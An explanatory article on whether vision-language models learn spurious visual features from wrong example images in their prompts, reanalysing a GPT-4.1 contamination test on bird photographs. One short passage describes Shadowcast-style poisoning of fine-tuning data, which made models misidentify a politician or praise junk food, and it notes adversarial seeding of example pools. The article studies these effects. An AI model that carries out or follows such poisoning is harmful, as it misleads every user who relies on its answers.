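# Contaminated example images in prompts to vision-language models, and whether the models learn spurious visual features from them

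## Example images in a prompt and how they become contaminated

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, and sort large collections of pictures by content. For sorting, it often helps to include a few example images in the prompt (the model's input), because a name like "rufous crown" may be too vague on its own. The model's answer then depends partly on these examples, some of which may be wrong. For instance, an image offered as an example of a bird with a rufous, or reddish-brown, crown may show a bird with striped wings and a black head. The model might still apply the concept as named, or it might start to count striped wings as part of it.

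### Several images in one prompt

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder converts each picture into a series of numerical vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the result. The language model receives a prompt with ten pictures as one long sequence in which stretches of image vectors alternate with stretches of text. Only the surrounding text and the order of the sequence mark a picture as an example.

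A zero-shot prompt contains only a question and the image it is about. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples, called "shots", before them. In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, give the example of a picture of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model will often answer "2", because peacocks have two. If the prompt also includes a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a picture of a parrot with the answer "2", the model's answer for the peacock changes to "3". The model could already count the legs, and the examples made it clear that counting was the task.

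They write this down as a sum over possible ways of answering:

$$p(y \mid I, Q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{s} p(y \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the examples and $y$ the answer. The index $s$ runs over methods, such as "recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs" or "count the legs in the picture". The examples appear only in the last factor, so they change how much weight each method gets but not the methods themselves. If that is roughly right, a bad example does harm by giving more weight to a bad method, which could be "say yes if there is a rufous crown or a striped wing". To use that method, the model would still need to be able to see striped wings. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, which the models did unreliably without examples, adding examples did not consistently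 improve their counts.

### Demonstrations and reference sets

A demonstration is an image in the prompt together with its answer, such as the picture of the five-legged dog with the answer "5". Much of the research on in-context learning uses prompts that contain demonstrations.

A reference set is a group of images that a prompt presents together as examples of one named concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) uses reference sets to label images in bulk. Each request to OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4.1 contains the name of a concept, a grid of 25 images that are supposed to show it, and a second grid of 25 images for the model to mark as "present" or "absent". The grids save money, since sending the images to be labelled one at a time would have raised the bill for ImageNet, a very large photo collection, from $370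 to $9,250.

Demonstrations usually come with a mix of answers, which gives the model some idea of what does not count as the concept. A reference set contains only positives, so the model has only the concept's name to judge where the concept ends. If a few of the 25 pictures show striped wings, the set has no striped wing marked "absent" to correct the impression that stripes are part of the concept.

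A bad demonstration might label a picture of a dog "cat", and a reader or a model can notice the mismatch. The pictures in a reference set have no text of their own, so the mistake is in the choice of picture.

### How wrong images get in

The stated concept, A, is the one named in the prompt, which the model is supposed to find. The contaminating concept, B, is what the wrong example images show instead. The contamination rate is the share of example images that are wrong.

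Automatic selection is probably the least visible source of contamination, since nobody may ever look at the images. In the pipeline of De Santis and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder first splits the internal activity of an image classifier into units, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable feature. GPT-4.1 then names the unit after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't, and the 25 images that activate it most become the reference set. The images may not match the name, because they are chosen by how strongly they activate the unit, and De Santis and colleagues treat the name as only a hypothesis. If a unit responds to long tails and, more weakly, to bare branches, it will probably be named "long tail", but some of the 25 images may show a short-tailed bird on a bare branch. A program that retrieves examples by their similarity to the new image has a related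 weakness, because it measures resemblance but doesn't check whether the labels in its pool are correct.

People make labelling errors too. CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, comes with 312 attributes such as belly colour. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds judged each attribute, and some distinctions are very fine, such as red versus rufous bellies. A "rufous belly" reference set built from those labels will likely include some red bellies. This contamination differs from the branch example because B closely resembles A, and even careful people might disagree about individual pictures.

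Finally, an adversary who can add images to the pool can pick B on purpose.

Contaminating a prompt differs from poisoning training data, which researchers studied in vision-language models before most of the work on contaminated prompts. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) imperceptibly altered photographs of one concept so that a vision encoder represented them like photographs of another, and gave them captions that looked correct to a human. As few as 50 such samples in the fine-tuning data could make a model misidentify a politician or praise junk food as healthy. Because poisoned training data changes the model's weights, the damage reaches every later user, including those with harmless prompts. The effect of a contaminated prompt ends when someone removes the bad images, but contamination requires no access to the training process and can easily happen by accident.

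### What text-only models led researchers to expect

Most of the early intuitions about wrong examples come from language models that handle only text. They pull in opposite directions.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters 16 demonstrations each, then replaced the correct answers with random ones from the permitted list. Performance typically dropped by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it more, usually by 3 to 16 points. They interpreted this to mean that demonstrations mainly convey what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and what format to use, and that the pairing of inputs with answers matters much less.

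The result suggesting that a few wrong pictures are harmless has not held up as a general rule. It was an average that hid large differences between datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalyzed 17 datasets and found that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of wrong labels, or roughly 6 points at a contamination rate of 20%. On one hate-speech dataset, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points. The tasks on which wrong labels made little difference were largely ones the model could barely do in the first place, so a null result in this area may only mean that the model learned nothing from its examples.

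The number of examples matters as well. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five faulty worked examples made little difference, but 40 halved accuracy on date and arithmetic problems.

The pattern of the errors also matters, and this seems the most relevant finding for reference sets. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the finding that random labels are harmless, then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. On test items from the other class, accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of those models still got 42% right when seven of the eight demonstrations had the misleading label, but none when all eight did. A reference set also has a single label throughout, but the comparison is loose because these models were copying a word from the answer position, which isn't where the concept's name appears in a reference set.

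Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied a less extreme and more practical case, in which models choose from a fixed list of options with help from labelled examples retrieved for their similarity to the input. When 30% of the pool of examples had wrong but plausible labels, the main model lost 7.0 points of accuracy and six others lost 12.6 on average. Wrong labels lowered accuracy more when they all named the same rival option than when they were scattered over several, by 13.8 points on the main model and by 2.8 to 10.1 on the other six. A reference set in which every wrong image shows the same B is much closer to the single-rival case than to the scattered one.

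Better models might be more likely to follow bad examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in demonstrations, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers by the labels' usual meanings, so accuracy well below 50% shows that a model followed the flipped examples. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Instruction tuning weakened this effect. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% when all the labels were flipped, while its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance.

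Later work supports the trend with size but not a sharp division between small and large models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that larger models are more easily influenced by the examples in a prompt. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned flipped labels on some tasks, including models with just over a billion parameters.

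Demonstrations with inverted labels often just confuse a model. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight demonstrations, and its average accuracy over eight tasks was 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with inverted ones. On film reviews, its accuracy with inverted labels was just under 50%, so it had lost the old rule without properly learning the new one. More examples can push a model further. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did learn to flip its labels, though this took far more demonstrations than adopting a persona. However, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) concluded that examples never fully overcome the meanings a model learned in training, and in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for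 Efficient Adaptation* (December 2025), in-context learning alone still did very badly on flipped labels.

A contaminated reference set conflicts with the name less than flipped labels do, because most of its images still show A. To fit every example, a model could apply the name to any image that shows A or B, and it would still recognise A correctly. It would be wrong only on new images that show B without A, and those errors might barely change its overall accuracy.

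Models may not learn much from example images at all, a complication that text-only work did not face. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, on two tasks where it had to work out a rule from demonstrations. The model scored 99.8% with text demonstrations, 78.3% with images and an instruction that hinted at the rule, and 44.8% with images and a generic instruction. It could read the images, since it scored almost perfectly when it first transcribed them into words. Larger models seem to learn more from images. Wang and colleagues found that, with 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family gained 27.2 points on images like the three-legged peacock, while small models barely reacted even when the demonstrations' labels were shuffled.

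If a few wrong images don't change a model's answers, the model may be relying on the meaning of the concept, or it may hardly be using the images. If it does use them, will a minority of pictures showing B change what it classifies as A?

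## What counts as a spurious association learned from examples

Suppose a prompt asks a model to find birds with a rufous crown, but five of its 25 reference images show birds with striped wings instead. The model then reports a rufous crown in a new picture of a black-headed bird with striped wings. The five wrong images may have caused this mistake, but the model might have made the same mistake with 25 correct images.

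A definition therefore has to compare a prompt with contaminated examples to one with clean examples. A model has learned a spurious association from its examples if contaminating them with B makes it more likely to report A in images that show B without A. De Santis and colleagues call an image that shows B without A a poisoned negative, and an ordinary test image without A a standard negative. The false positive rate is the share of images without A in which the model reports A. A model is faithful to the stated concept if it judges new images by the meaning of the named concept, even when some examples contradict that meaning.

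Older work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, uses a similar idea. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) concede that a spurious feature is hard to define properly and offer a practical definition. A feature becomes spurious when it merely tends to appear with a class and the classifier learns it as part of the class. It becomes harmful when it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class. In ImageNet, 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers trained on ImageNet label a feeder with no bird near it "hummingbird". In effect, they have replaced the class "hummingbird" with "hummingbird or feeder", which may not lower their test scores.

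When the example pictures of hummingbirds also show feeders, a model could learn to associate feeders with the class name. Those pictures never contradict the name, because each one also shows a hummingbird. A contaminated reference set for the class "rufous crown" could similarly lead a model to learn the rule "rufous crown or striped wing". But a picture of a bird with striped wings and a black head contradicts the class name, so the model could disregard it on that basis.

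### Similar effects with other causes

Wrong reference images can make a model worse at the whole task. Its false positive rate then rises as much on birds with yellow bellies or hooked bills as on birds with striped wings. Overall accuracy, which most of the text-only experiments measured, can't distinguish this general decline from a spurious association. Distinguishing them requires comparing false positive rates on negatives that show B and negatives that don't.

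A model may also copy the most common answer in its prompt. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by balancing the answers in their demonstrations wherever they could. A reference set can't be balanced because all its images are positives, so it might bias a model towards answering "present" on every new image. But a clean set and a contaminated one contain the same number of positives, so this bias should be about the same in both. If it does differ, it should again affect all negatives, not just those with B.

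The definition is harder to apply when a name is vague. The name "small nevus" doesn't specify how small the nevus, or mole, must be. If several reference images show medium-sized moles, a sensible reader would probably conclude that the person who chose them counts medium-sized moles as small. Similarly, a reader shown a few birds with orange-brown heads would probably take "rufous crown" to include that color. Reference images are meant to clarify names like these, so a model that adjusts its reading of the name is using them as intended. But its false positive rate on medium-sized moles would still go up, as the definition of a spurious association requires.

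Whether such a change is a mistake depends on whether the name could reasonably include B, and measuring error rates can't settle that. An experimenter can mostly avoid the problem by choosing a B that the name clearly excludes, such as a striped wing when the name describes a crown. For closer pairs, such as red and rufous bellies, it would help to give people the same reference images and see whether they also apply the name to B.

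### Crossing the references with the test images

An experiment needs four conditions to distinguish a spurious association from a general loss of accuracy or from copying. They combine a clean or contaminated reference set with test images that lack A and either show B or don't. The false positive rates below are invented.

| | Negatives with B | Negatives without B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean references | 14% | 12% |
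| Contaminated references | 29% | 17% |

Contamination raised the false positive rate by 15 points on images with B and by 5 points on the others. A general loss of accuracy or a general push towards "present" would explain the 5 points. Subtracting them leaves 10 points for the spurious association. With $F$ for the false positive rate, this difference-in-differences is

$$\Delta = \left(F^{\text{contaminated}}_{B} - F^{\text{clean}}_{B}\right) - \left(F^{\text{contaminated}}_{\text{no }B} - F^{\text{clean}}_{\text{no }B}\right)$$

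and here $\Delta = (29 - 14) - (17 - 12) = 10$ percentage points.

Comparing only the two numbers in the bottom row, without the clean references, can misstate the effect. In this table it would give 12 points, which is slightly too high because the model's error rate with clean examples was already 2 points higher on images with B. The comparison can also underestimate the effect. If striped wings happened to belong to birds that obviously have no rufous crown, the clean error rates might be 6% with B and 14% without. Contamination could then raise both to 17%, and the bottom row would show no difference despite an effect of 8 points. The experiment that De Santis and colleagues ran on bird photographs has only the bottom-row numbers.

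In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured associations that models bring from training. They divided images into four groups by whether an object and a suspected cue were present. Among images without the object, they subtracted the false positive rate for those without the cue from the rate for those with it. $\Delta$ is this gap under contaminated references minus the same gap under clean ones. Images that show the cue without the object are critical to both measurements. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such images to train a model to drop an association.

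Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning for examples that help. Demonstrations greatly improved their largest model's score on pictures like the three-legged peacock but raised its score on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 points. If the demonstrations had mainly taught the model the answer format, both scores should have risen about equally.

Even with all four numbers, $\Delta$ can be misleading when the clean rates are far apart. Suppose that with clean references the rates are 20% on images with B and 2% on the others, and that contamination roughly doubles the odds of a "present" answer on every image. The rates become about 34% and 4%, so $\Delta$ is about 12 points although contamination did nothing specific to B. Comparing the change in odds as well can reveal this. In the table above, the odds of a false positive grew 2.5-fold on images with B and 1.5-fold on the others, so the effect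 was still larger on images with B.

The test also needs many images, because $\Delta$ combines the random error of four rates. With the invented rates and 300 separate images in each condition, the 95% margin of error is almost 9 points either way, so the 10-point effect would barely exceed it. To detect a 3-point effect reliably, an experimenter would need around 5,000 images per condition. Showing the same test images after both reference sets should reduce that number, since some images are hard under any prompt.

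"Standard negative" means only that A is absent, so if B is common, many standard negatives will show B by accident and shrink the measured effect unless the experimenter removes them. Another reference set, in which the five wrong images all show different things, would also be useful. Bodner found that wrong text labels did more damage when they all named the same rival option, and this set would test whether repetition also matters for images.

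### Removing the name

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the model may have detected the striped wings but still relied on the concept's name, or it may not have used the reference images. To tell these apart, the experimenter can repeat all four conditions without the concept's name, telling the model only that the reference images share a feature and asking which new images have it.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 points with the name and 30 without it. Then the model can evidently pick up B from five pictures, and the name almost completely prevents this, which would be good evidence that the model is faithful to the stated concept. If $\Delta$ is 2 points in both versions, the contamination had little effect even without the name, so there is no evidence that the name protected the model.

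Without a name, "A or B" may be the best available description of the images, so it is not a mistake. The nameless version therefore measures only how strongly the pictures can influence the answers. A model might also identify a short bill or a leafy background as the shared feature of 25 birds, so the experimenter should first check that it finds A when the references are clean. Some experiments approximate this version with made-up words that only pictures define.

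### The weight of five wrong pictures

One influential theory of in-context learning gives a way to calculate how much a few wrong images should change a reader's mind about what a name means. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a text usually keeps to one subject and form. A language model therefore predicts the next word better if it infers the kind of text it is reading, which they call the latent concept. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the model can infer that the examples are short biographies in which a nationality follows a name, and so answer "Polish".

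In their account the model does this by averaging over all the concepts it knows, with more weight on those that fit the prompt. The sum over methods of answering that Wang and colleagues use has the same form. For a reference set, the concepts are the possible meanings of the name:

$$p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{name}, \text{images}) \;\propto\; p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{name}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{image}_i \mid \text{meaning})$$

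The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible a meaning is given only the name. Each image then multiplies the weight of a meaning by how likely that image would be if the meaning were correct, so the weight of a wrong meaning relative to the right one can shrink exponentially as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, if the right concept is sufficiently distinguishable from every other. Each example must carry more information about the concept than the prompt's format obscures. The format is odd because ordinary text doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name.

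They also found that longer examples reduce errors, because both the inputs and their pairing with answers carry information about the concept. This makes the theory easier to apply to reference images, which have no individual answers.

Take an invented reference set with 20 images that show A and 5 that show B without A, and consider two possible meanings of the name:

- The name means A, and 5% of the images are errors. A tenth of the errors happen to show B, so the probability of an image with B is 0.005. The probability of an image with A is 0.95.
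- The name means "A or B", and the images are a mixture of 80% A and 20% B. The probabilities are 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A.

Each image of A slightly favours the narrower meaning, by 0.95 to 0.8. Each image of B favours the wider one by 0.2 to 0.005, or 40 to 1. Over the whole set, the ratio in favour of "A or B" is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.95}\right)^{20} \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.005}\right)^{5} \approx 0.032 \times 102{,}400{,}000 \approx 3.3 \text{ million}$$

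Only a very strong prior can outweigh this. Even if the name alone made A a thousand times more plausible than "A or B", the images would still leave "A or B" ahead by about 3,300 to 1.

The prior against any particular B might be quite strong, though, because B could have been many different attributes. Suppose a reader allows a 1% chance that the name covers one extra attribute and spreads that chance evenly over the 311 others in CUB. "Rufous crown or striped wing" then starts with a probability of about 0.003%, and after the 25 images the odds in its favor are only about 100 to 1.

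The result also depends heavily on how many images are wrong. With 24 images of A and one of B, the same calculation slightly favours plain A. With two images of B, the odds favour "A or B" by about 31 to 1, and with three by about 1,500 to 1, because several images with the same feature look more like a pattern than an accident.

The pattern is less convincing if B is common. Many birds have black eyes, so a careless selection will include many birds with black eyes whatever the concept is. In the next table, there are still 20 images of A, 5 of B and a 5% error rate, and only the share of errors that show B changes.

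| Share of errors that show B | Probability of a B image if the name means A | Ratio in favour of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 3.3 million to 1 |
| 25% | 0.0125 | 34,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 1,050 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 33 to 1 |

If the reader also expects 20% of the images to be errors, and all the errors to show B, the ratio drops to exactly 1 to 1.

This last case is realistic. The name may well mean A while the process that chose the images tends to confuse A with B, as when a unit inside a classifier responds to both long tails and bare branches. That explanation fits the 25 images as well as "A or B" does, so the choice between them depends on the prior. A model that kept to A could therefore still be using all the evidence in the images. The figure of 3.3 million applies only if the reader assumes that errors are rare and random.

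The calculation also assumes that the reader sees B in each wrong image and considers it a candidate. A real model may get 25 small pictures in one grid, and the wrong ones show bills, branches and postures as well as striped wings. It may also give pictures less weight than it should, as the weak results with image demonstrations suggest. If each picture counted for a fifth of its proper weight (the fifth root of its ratio), the combined ratio of 3.3 million to 1 would shrink to 20 to 1, and a modest prior for A would be enough to keep the model favoring A.

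The proof concerns an idealised language model that fits its training text perfectly. It assumes that a single concept from the model's training generated all the examples, independently of each other. A contaminated set satisfies the single-concept assumption only if "A or B" or "A with errors" counts as a concept. Images selected by the same faulty process are also hardly independent. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that relaxes some of these assumptions. For vision-language models, the theory is probably best used to identify which features of a reference set should matter, such as the number of wrong images and how common B is, rather than to predict the size of the effect.

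### Associations that models bring from training

Models can make the same kind of mistake with no examples in the prompt, because of associations in their training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of such associations, called SpuriVerse. The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged the errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of them. In a typical case, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visibly shining.

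To check that the cue was responsible, they generated ten images with it and ten without for each question, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. This left 124 types of spurious association.

All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original 124 pictures. In the published version, the best score is 35.0%, from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the June 2025 preprint, two open models tied for the best score at 37.9%, and the best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%. The same models scored between 68% and 85% on questions drawn at random from the same sources. Scores below chance suggest that the cue leads models to a particular wrong answer and doesn't just confuse them. However, part of the gap comes from selection, because the original set includes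 only questions that GPT-4o had already failed. On the generated images with the cue, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 50.5%.

*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores from a system in which a text-only language model did the reasoning. That model had no access to the picture and could only send simple questions to a vision-language model, such as whether a mug is red. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering those questions, the system scored 53.8%, compared with 37.5% when Qwen answered on its own. These figures cover about 1,200 questions, so they aren't comparable with the 35.0% on the 124 originals. Ye and colleagues also noticed that more than 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse were option B, and they shuffled the options. Without shuffling, a model that tends to choose the second option could score well regardless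 of the pictures. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Other tests found similar associations. Hosseini and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a non-existent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. The researchers selected the most influential cue for each object, so their results describe bad cases rather than typical ones. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that nearly all the models it covered were vulnerable, and some newer models were more vulnerable than their predecessors. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 versions of models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text but don't write answers. The size and curation of the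 training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design choices.

Prompts may not be able to do much about these associations. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still about chance. Hosseini and colleagues found that naming the misleading cue in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on the generated images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on types of association not included in that training, but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Shortcuts often give the right answer, so a model that stops using them can do worse on normal pictures.

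Associations from training affect a contamination test in two ways. If a model already connects A with B, its false positive rate on images with B will be high even with clean references, so we need the clean row of the table to subtract this baseline. The connection may also make "A or B" a more plausible meaning from the start, so that fewer wrong images are enough to shift the model to that meaning.

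But a poor score on SpuriVerse doesn't imply that contaminated examples easily mislead a model, and might even imply the opposite. A model that sticks to what it learned in training will answer "rainy" when it sees an umbrella, and for the same reason may keep to the usual meaning of "rufous crown" when five reference images show something else.

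## A controlled contamination test on bird photographs

The most direct evidence on contaminated reference sets comes from De Santis and colleagues, who presented their labelling pipeline at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. In an experiment described in an appendix, they deliberately put wrong bird pictures into the reference sets and checked whether GPT-4.1 then reported the stated concept in pictures that showed only the contaminating one. It made this mistake slightly more often than it did on ordinary negatives, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that GPT-4.1 relies mostly on the concept's name. Their results rule out a large average effect but not a moderate one, and the experiment has no condition that isolates the name's contribution.

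### Why the pipeline uses reference images

The pipeline builds a concept bottleneck model, a type of image classifier named after *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model scores a picture for a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the concepts that contributed most to the prediction were "black mask across eyes" and "gray body with white underparts". An explanation like this is useful only if the "black mask across eyes" score actually responds to black masks.

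Training the scoring step requires pictures labeled "present" or "absent" for each concept, and people have rarely labeled enough of them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the usual substitutes. Researchers can measure how well a picture matches the concept's name in a model like CLIP, run an object detector and keep detections above some score, or ask a vision-language model whether the concept is present. De Santis and colleagues chose the last option and had GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 pictures for each of 278 bird concepts.

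GPT-4.1 labels pictures according to each concept's name, and a new layer learns to score the concepts from those labels. The units of the sparse autoencoder could have served as concept scores without any labelling, but GPT-4.1 had only guessed what each unit responds to, and a wrong guess would have given a score a misleading name. The new layer's scores should fit the names even where the units don't.

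The references are meant to clarify vague names, but they come from the unit and may not match its name. If the unit behind "rufous crown" also responds to striped wings, the references may lead GPT-4.1 to label striped wings as rufous crowns. The finished classifier's explanation for identifying a black-headed bird may then include "rufous crown". About half the pictures GPT-4.1 has to label are ones that strongly activate the unit, so birds with striped wings and black heads would turn up in the batches quite often.

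### The benefit of correct references

De Santis and colleagues first measured how much correct reference pictures help. They used CUB because its 11,788 photographs have human labels to compare with GPT-4.1's answers. They dropped 19 of its 312 attributes because fewer than 50 pictures showed them, leaving 293. For each remaining attribute, GPT-4.1 labelled 25 pictures twice, once with only the attribute's name and once with 25 correct references as well. Over all 7,325 pictures, accuracy rose from 65.91% with the name alone to 69.46% with the references.

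They then kept the references but had GPT-4.1 label the 25 pictures one at a time instead of in a grid. Accuracy rose to 74.00%. They suspect that pictures in a grid interfere with each other and that the model can attend better to details when it sees a single picture.

The references raised accuracy by 3.55 points, or about 260 more correct labels, which is slightly less than one per batch of 25. Showing the pictures one at a time gained about 330 more. GPT-4.1's mistakes therefore came at least as much from difficulty reading the pictures as from uncertainty about what the concept covers.

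GPT-4.1 gains so little from 25 good pictures that it might not lose much from five bad ones. But 260 is a net figure, so the references could, for example, have corrected 600 labels and spoiled 340. The number of answers that changed would better measure how strongly the references influence the model, and comparing the two existing sets of answers would give that number.

### Five wrong pictures in 25

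The contamination test used the same 293 attributes. For each attribute A, De Santis and colleagues picked another attribute B at random and replaced five of the 25 references with pictures that showed B without A, for a contamination rate of 20%.

They also swapped one standard negative for a poisoned negative in the batch of pictures to be labelled. GPT-4.1 then marked all 25 pictures "present" or "absent" as usual. With one batch per attribute, this took 293 calls and produced 7,325 labels, 293 of them for poisoned negatives.

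GPT-4.1 wrongly reported A in 23.2% of the poisoned negatives and 19.8% of the standard negatives, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if both true rates were the same:

$$z = \frac{0.232 - 0.198}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \approx 1.4$$

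Here $\bar{p}$ is the false positive rate over all negatives, poisoned and standard, which is about 0.20. $n_1 = 293$ is the number of poisoned negatives, and $n_2$ is the number of standard negatives. The paper doesn't give $n_2$, but its other statistics imply that it is between about 3,100 and 4,200, so roughly half of each batch was negatives.

A $z$ of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.157. If the two true rates were equal and the other assumptions of the test held, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 16% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that contamination had no effect, although many people read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with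 more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstandings in every group, from students to people who teach statistics.

The other statistic, Cohen's $h$, measures how big the gap is:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.232} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.198} \approx 0.083$$

The reported value is 0.084, presumably because it was calculated from the unrounded rates. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a difference of a few percentage points can be a big change there. A rise from 1% to 4% has an $h$ of about 0.2, as does a rise from 20% to a little over 28%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but he advised researchers to avoid these conventions if their field offered something better.

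De Santis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 "does not meaningfully internalize" the wrong features. They think the model labels images mainly by the meaning of the concept's name, and that incidental features of the reference images have little influence, even when a fifth of those images conflict with the name.

Five wrong pictures of the same B are strong evidence to a reader who assumes errors are rare and random, so a model that followed the pictures should have shown a clear effect. GPT-4.1 also wasn't ignoring the reference grid completely, since correct references had improved its accuracy. It may therefore have used the pictures to clarify vague names but disregarded those that plainly contradicted the name.

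The result also rules out the most worrying possibility, that GPT-4.1 replaces A with "A or B" whenever it sees a contaminated set. If it had done so and recognised B in only half of the poisoned negatives, it would have answered "present" for that half and for about a fifth of the rest. Its false positive rate would then have been around 60%, far above the observed 23.2%.

### How large an effect the numbers allow

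De Santis and colleagues report no confidence interval or power calculation, but both can be estimated from their published rates. A rate of 23.2% on 293 poisoned negatives means 68 false positives. At the standard negatives' rate of 19.8%, there would have been 58, a difference of about ten pictures.

The gap is quite uncertain because there are so few pictures. Its standard error is about 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.5 to +8.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, and also with a true rate of 28% on poisoned negatives.

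A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is small, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The observed gap of 3.4 points fits the data best, and a gap of about 7 points fits roughly as well as no gap, because both are about equally far from 3.4.

The test's chance of reaching significance depended on the size of the true gap. The following figures assume 3,400 standard negatives with a false positive rate of 19.8%.

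| True gap (points) | Rate on poisoned negatives | Cohen's $h$ | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 23.2% | 0.08 | 30% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 0.12 | 53% |
| 7 | 26.8% | 0.17 | 79% |
| 8.5 | 28.3% | 0.20 | 91% |

If the true gap were exactly as large as the observed one, about seven in ten repetitions of the experiment would fail to detect it, so the test's power would be about 30%. This figure isn't extra evidence that the test was too small, because power calculated from the observed effect only restates the p-value, as Schmidt (2025) shows in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*. Any such test with a p-value of 0.157 would have a power of about 30% by this calculation, even a huge one that had found a trivially small gap. The confidence interval and the other rows of the table are more informative because they don't assume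 the observed gap is the true one. The test had a good chance of detecting a gap of 7 points or more, and about an even chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

Whether this is evidence that contamination doesn't matter depends on how large a gap can be and still be negligible. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend setting that limit explicitly, then checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within it in both directions from zero. For the bird test, the interval runs from about −0.8 to +7.6 points. The two kinds of negatives therefore count as equivalent if the limit is 8.5 points, Cohen's "small" effect at this base rate, but the data are inconclusive if it is 5 points.

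The larger limit seems defensible for the pipeline itself. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures that GPT-4.1 labels for a concept show B without A. GPT-4.1 would wrongly mark about 20 of them "present" even without contamination. Contamination would add three or four errors if the true effect is 3.4 points, and eight or nine if it is 8.5 points. Either increase is small compared with the roughly 300 labels in 1,000 that disagree with the human ones, given the accuracy of 69.46%.

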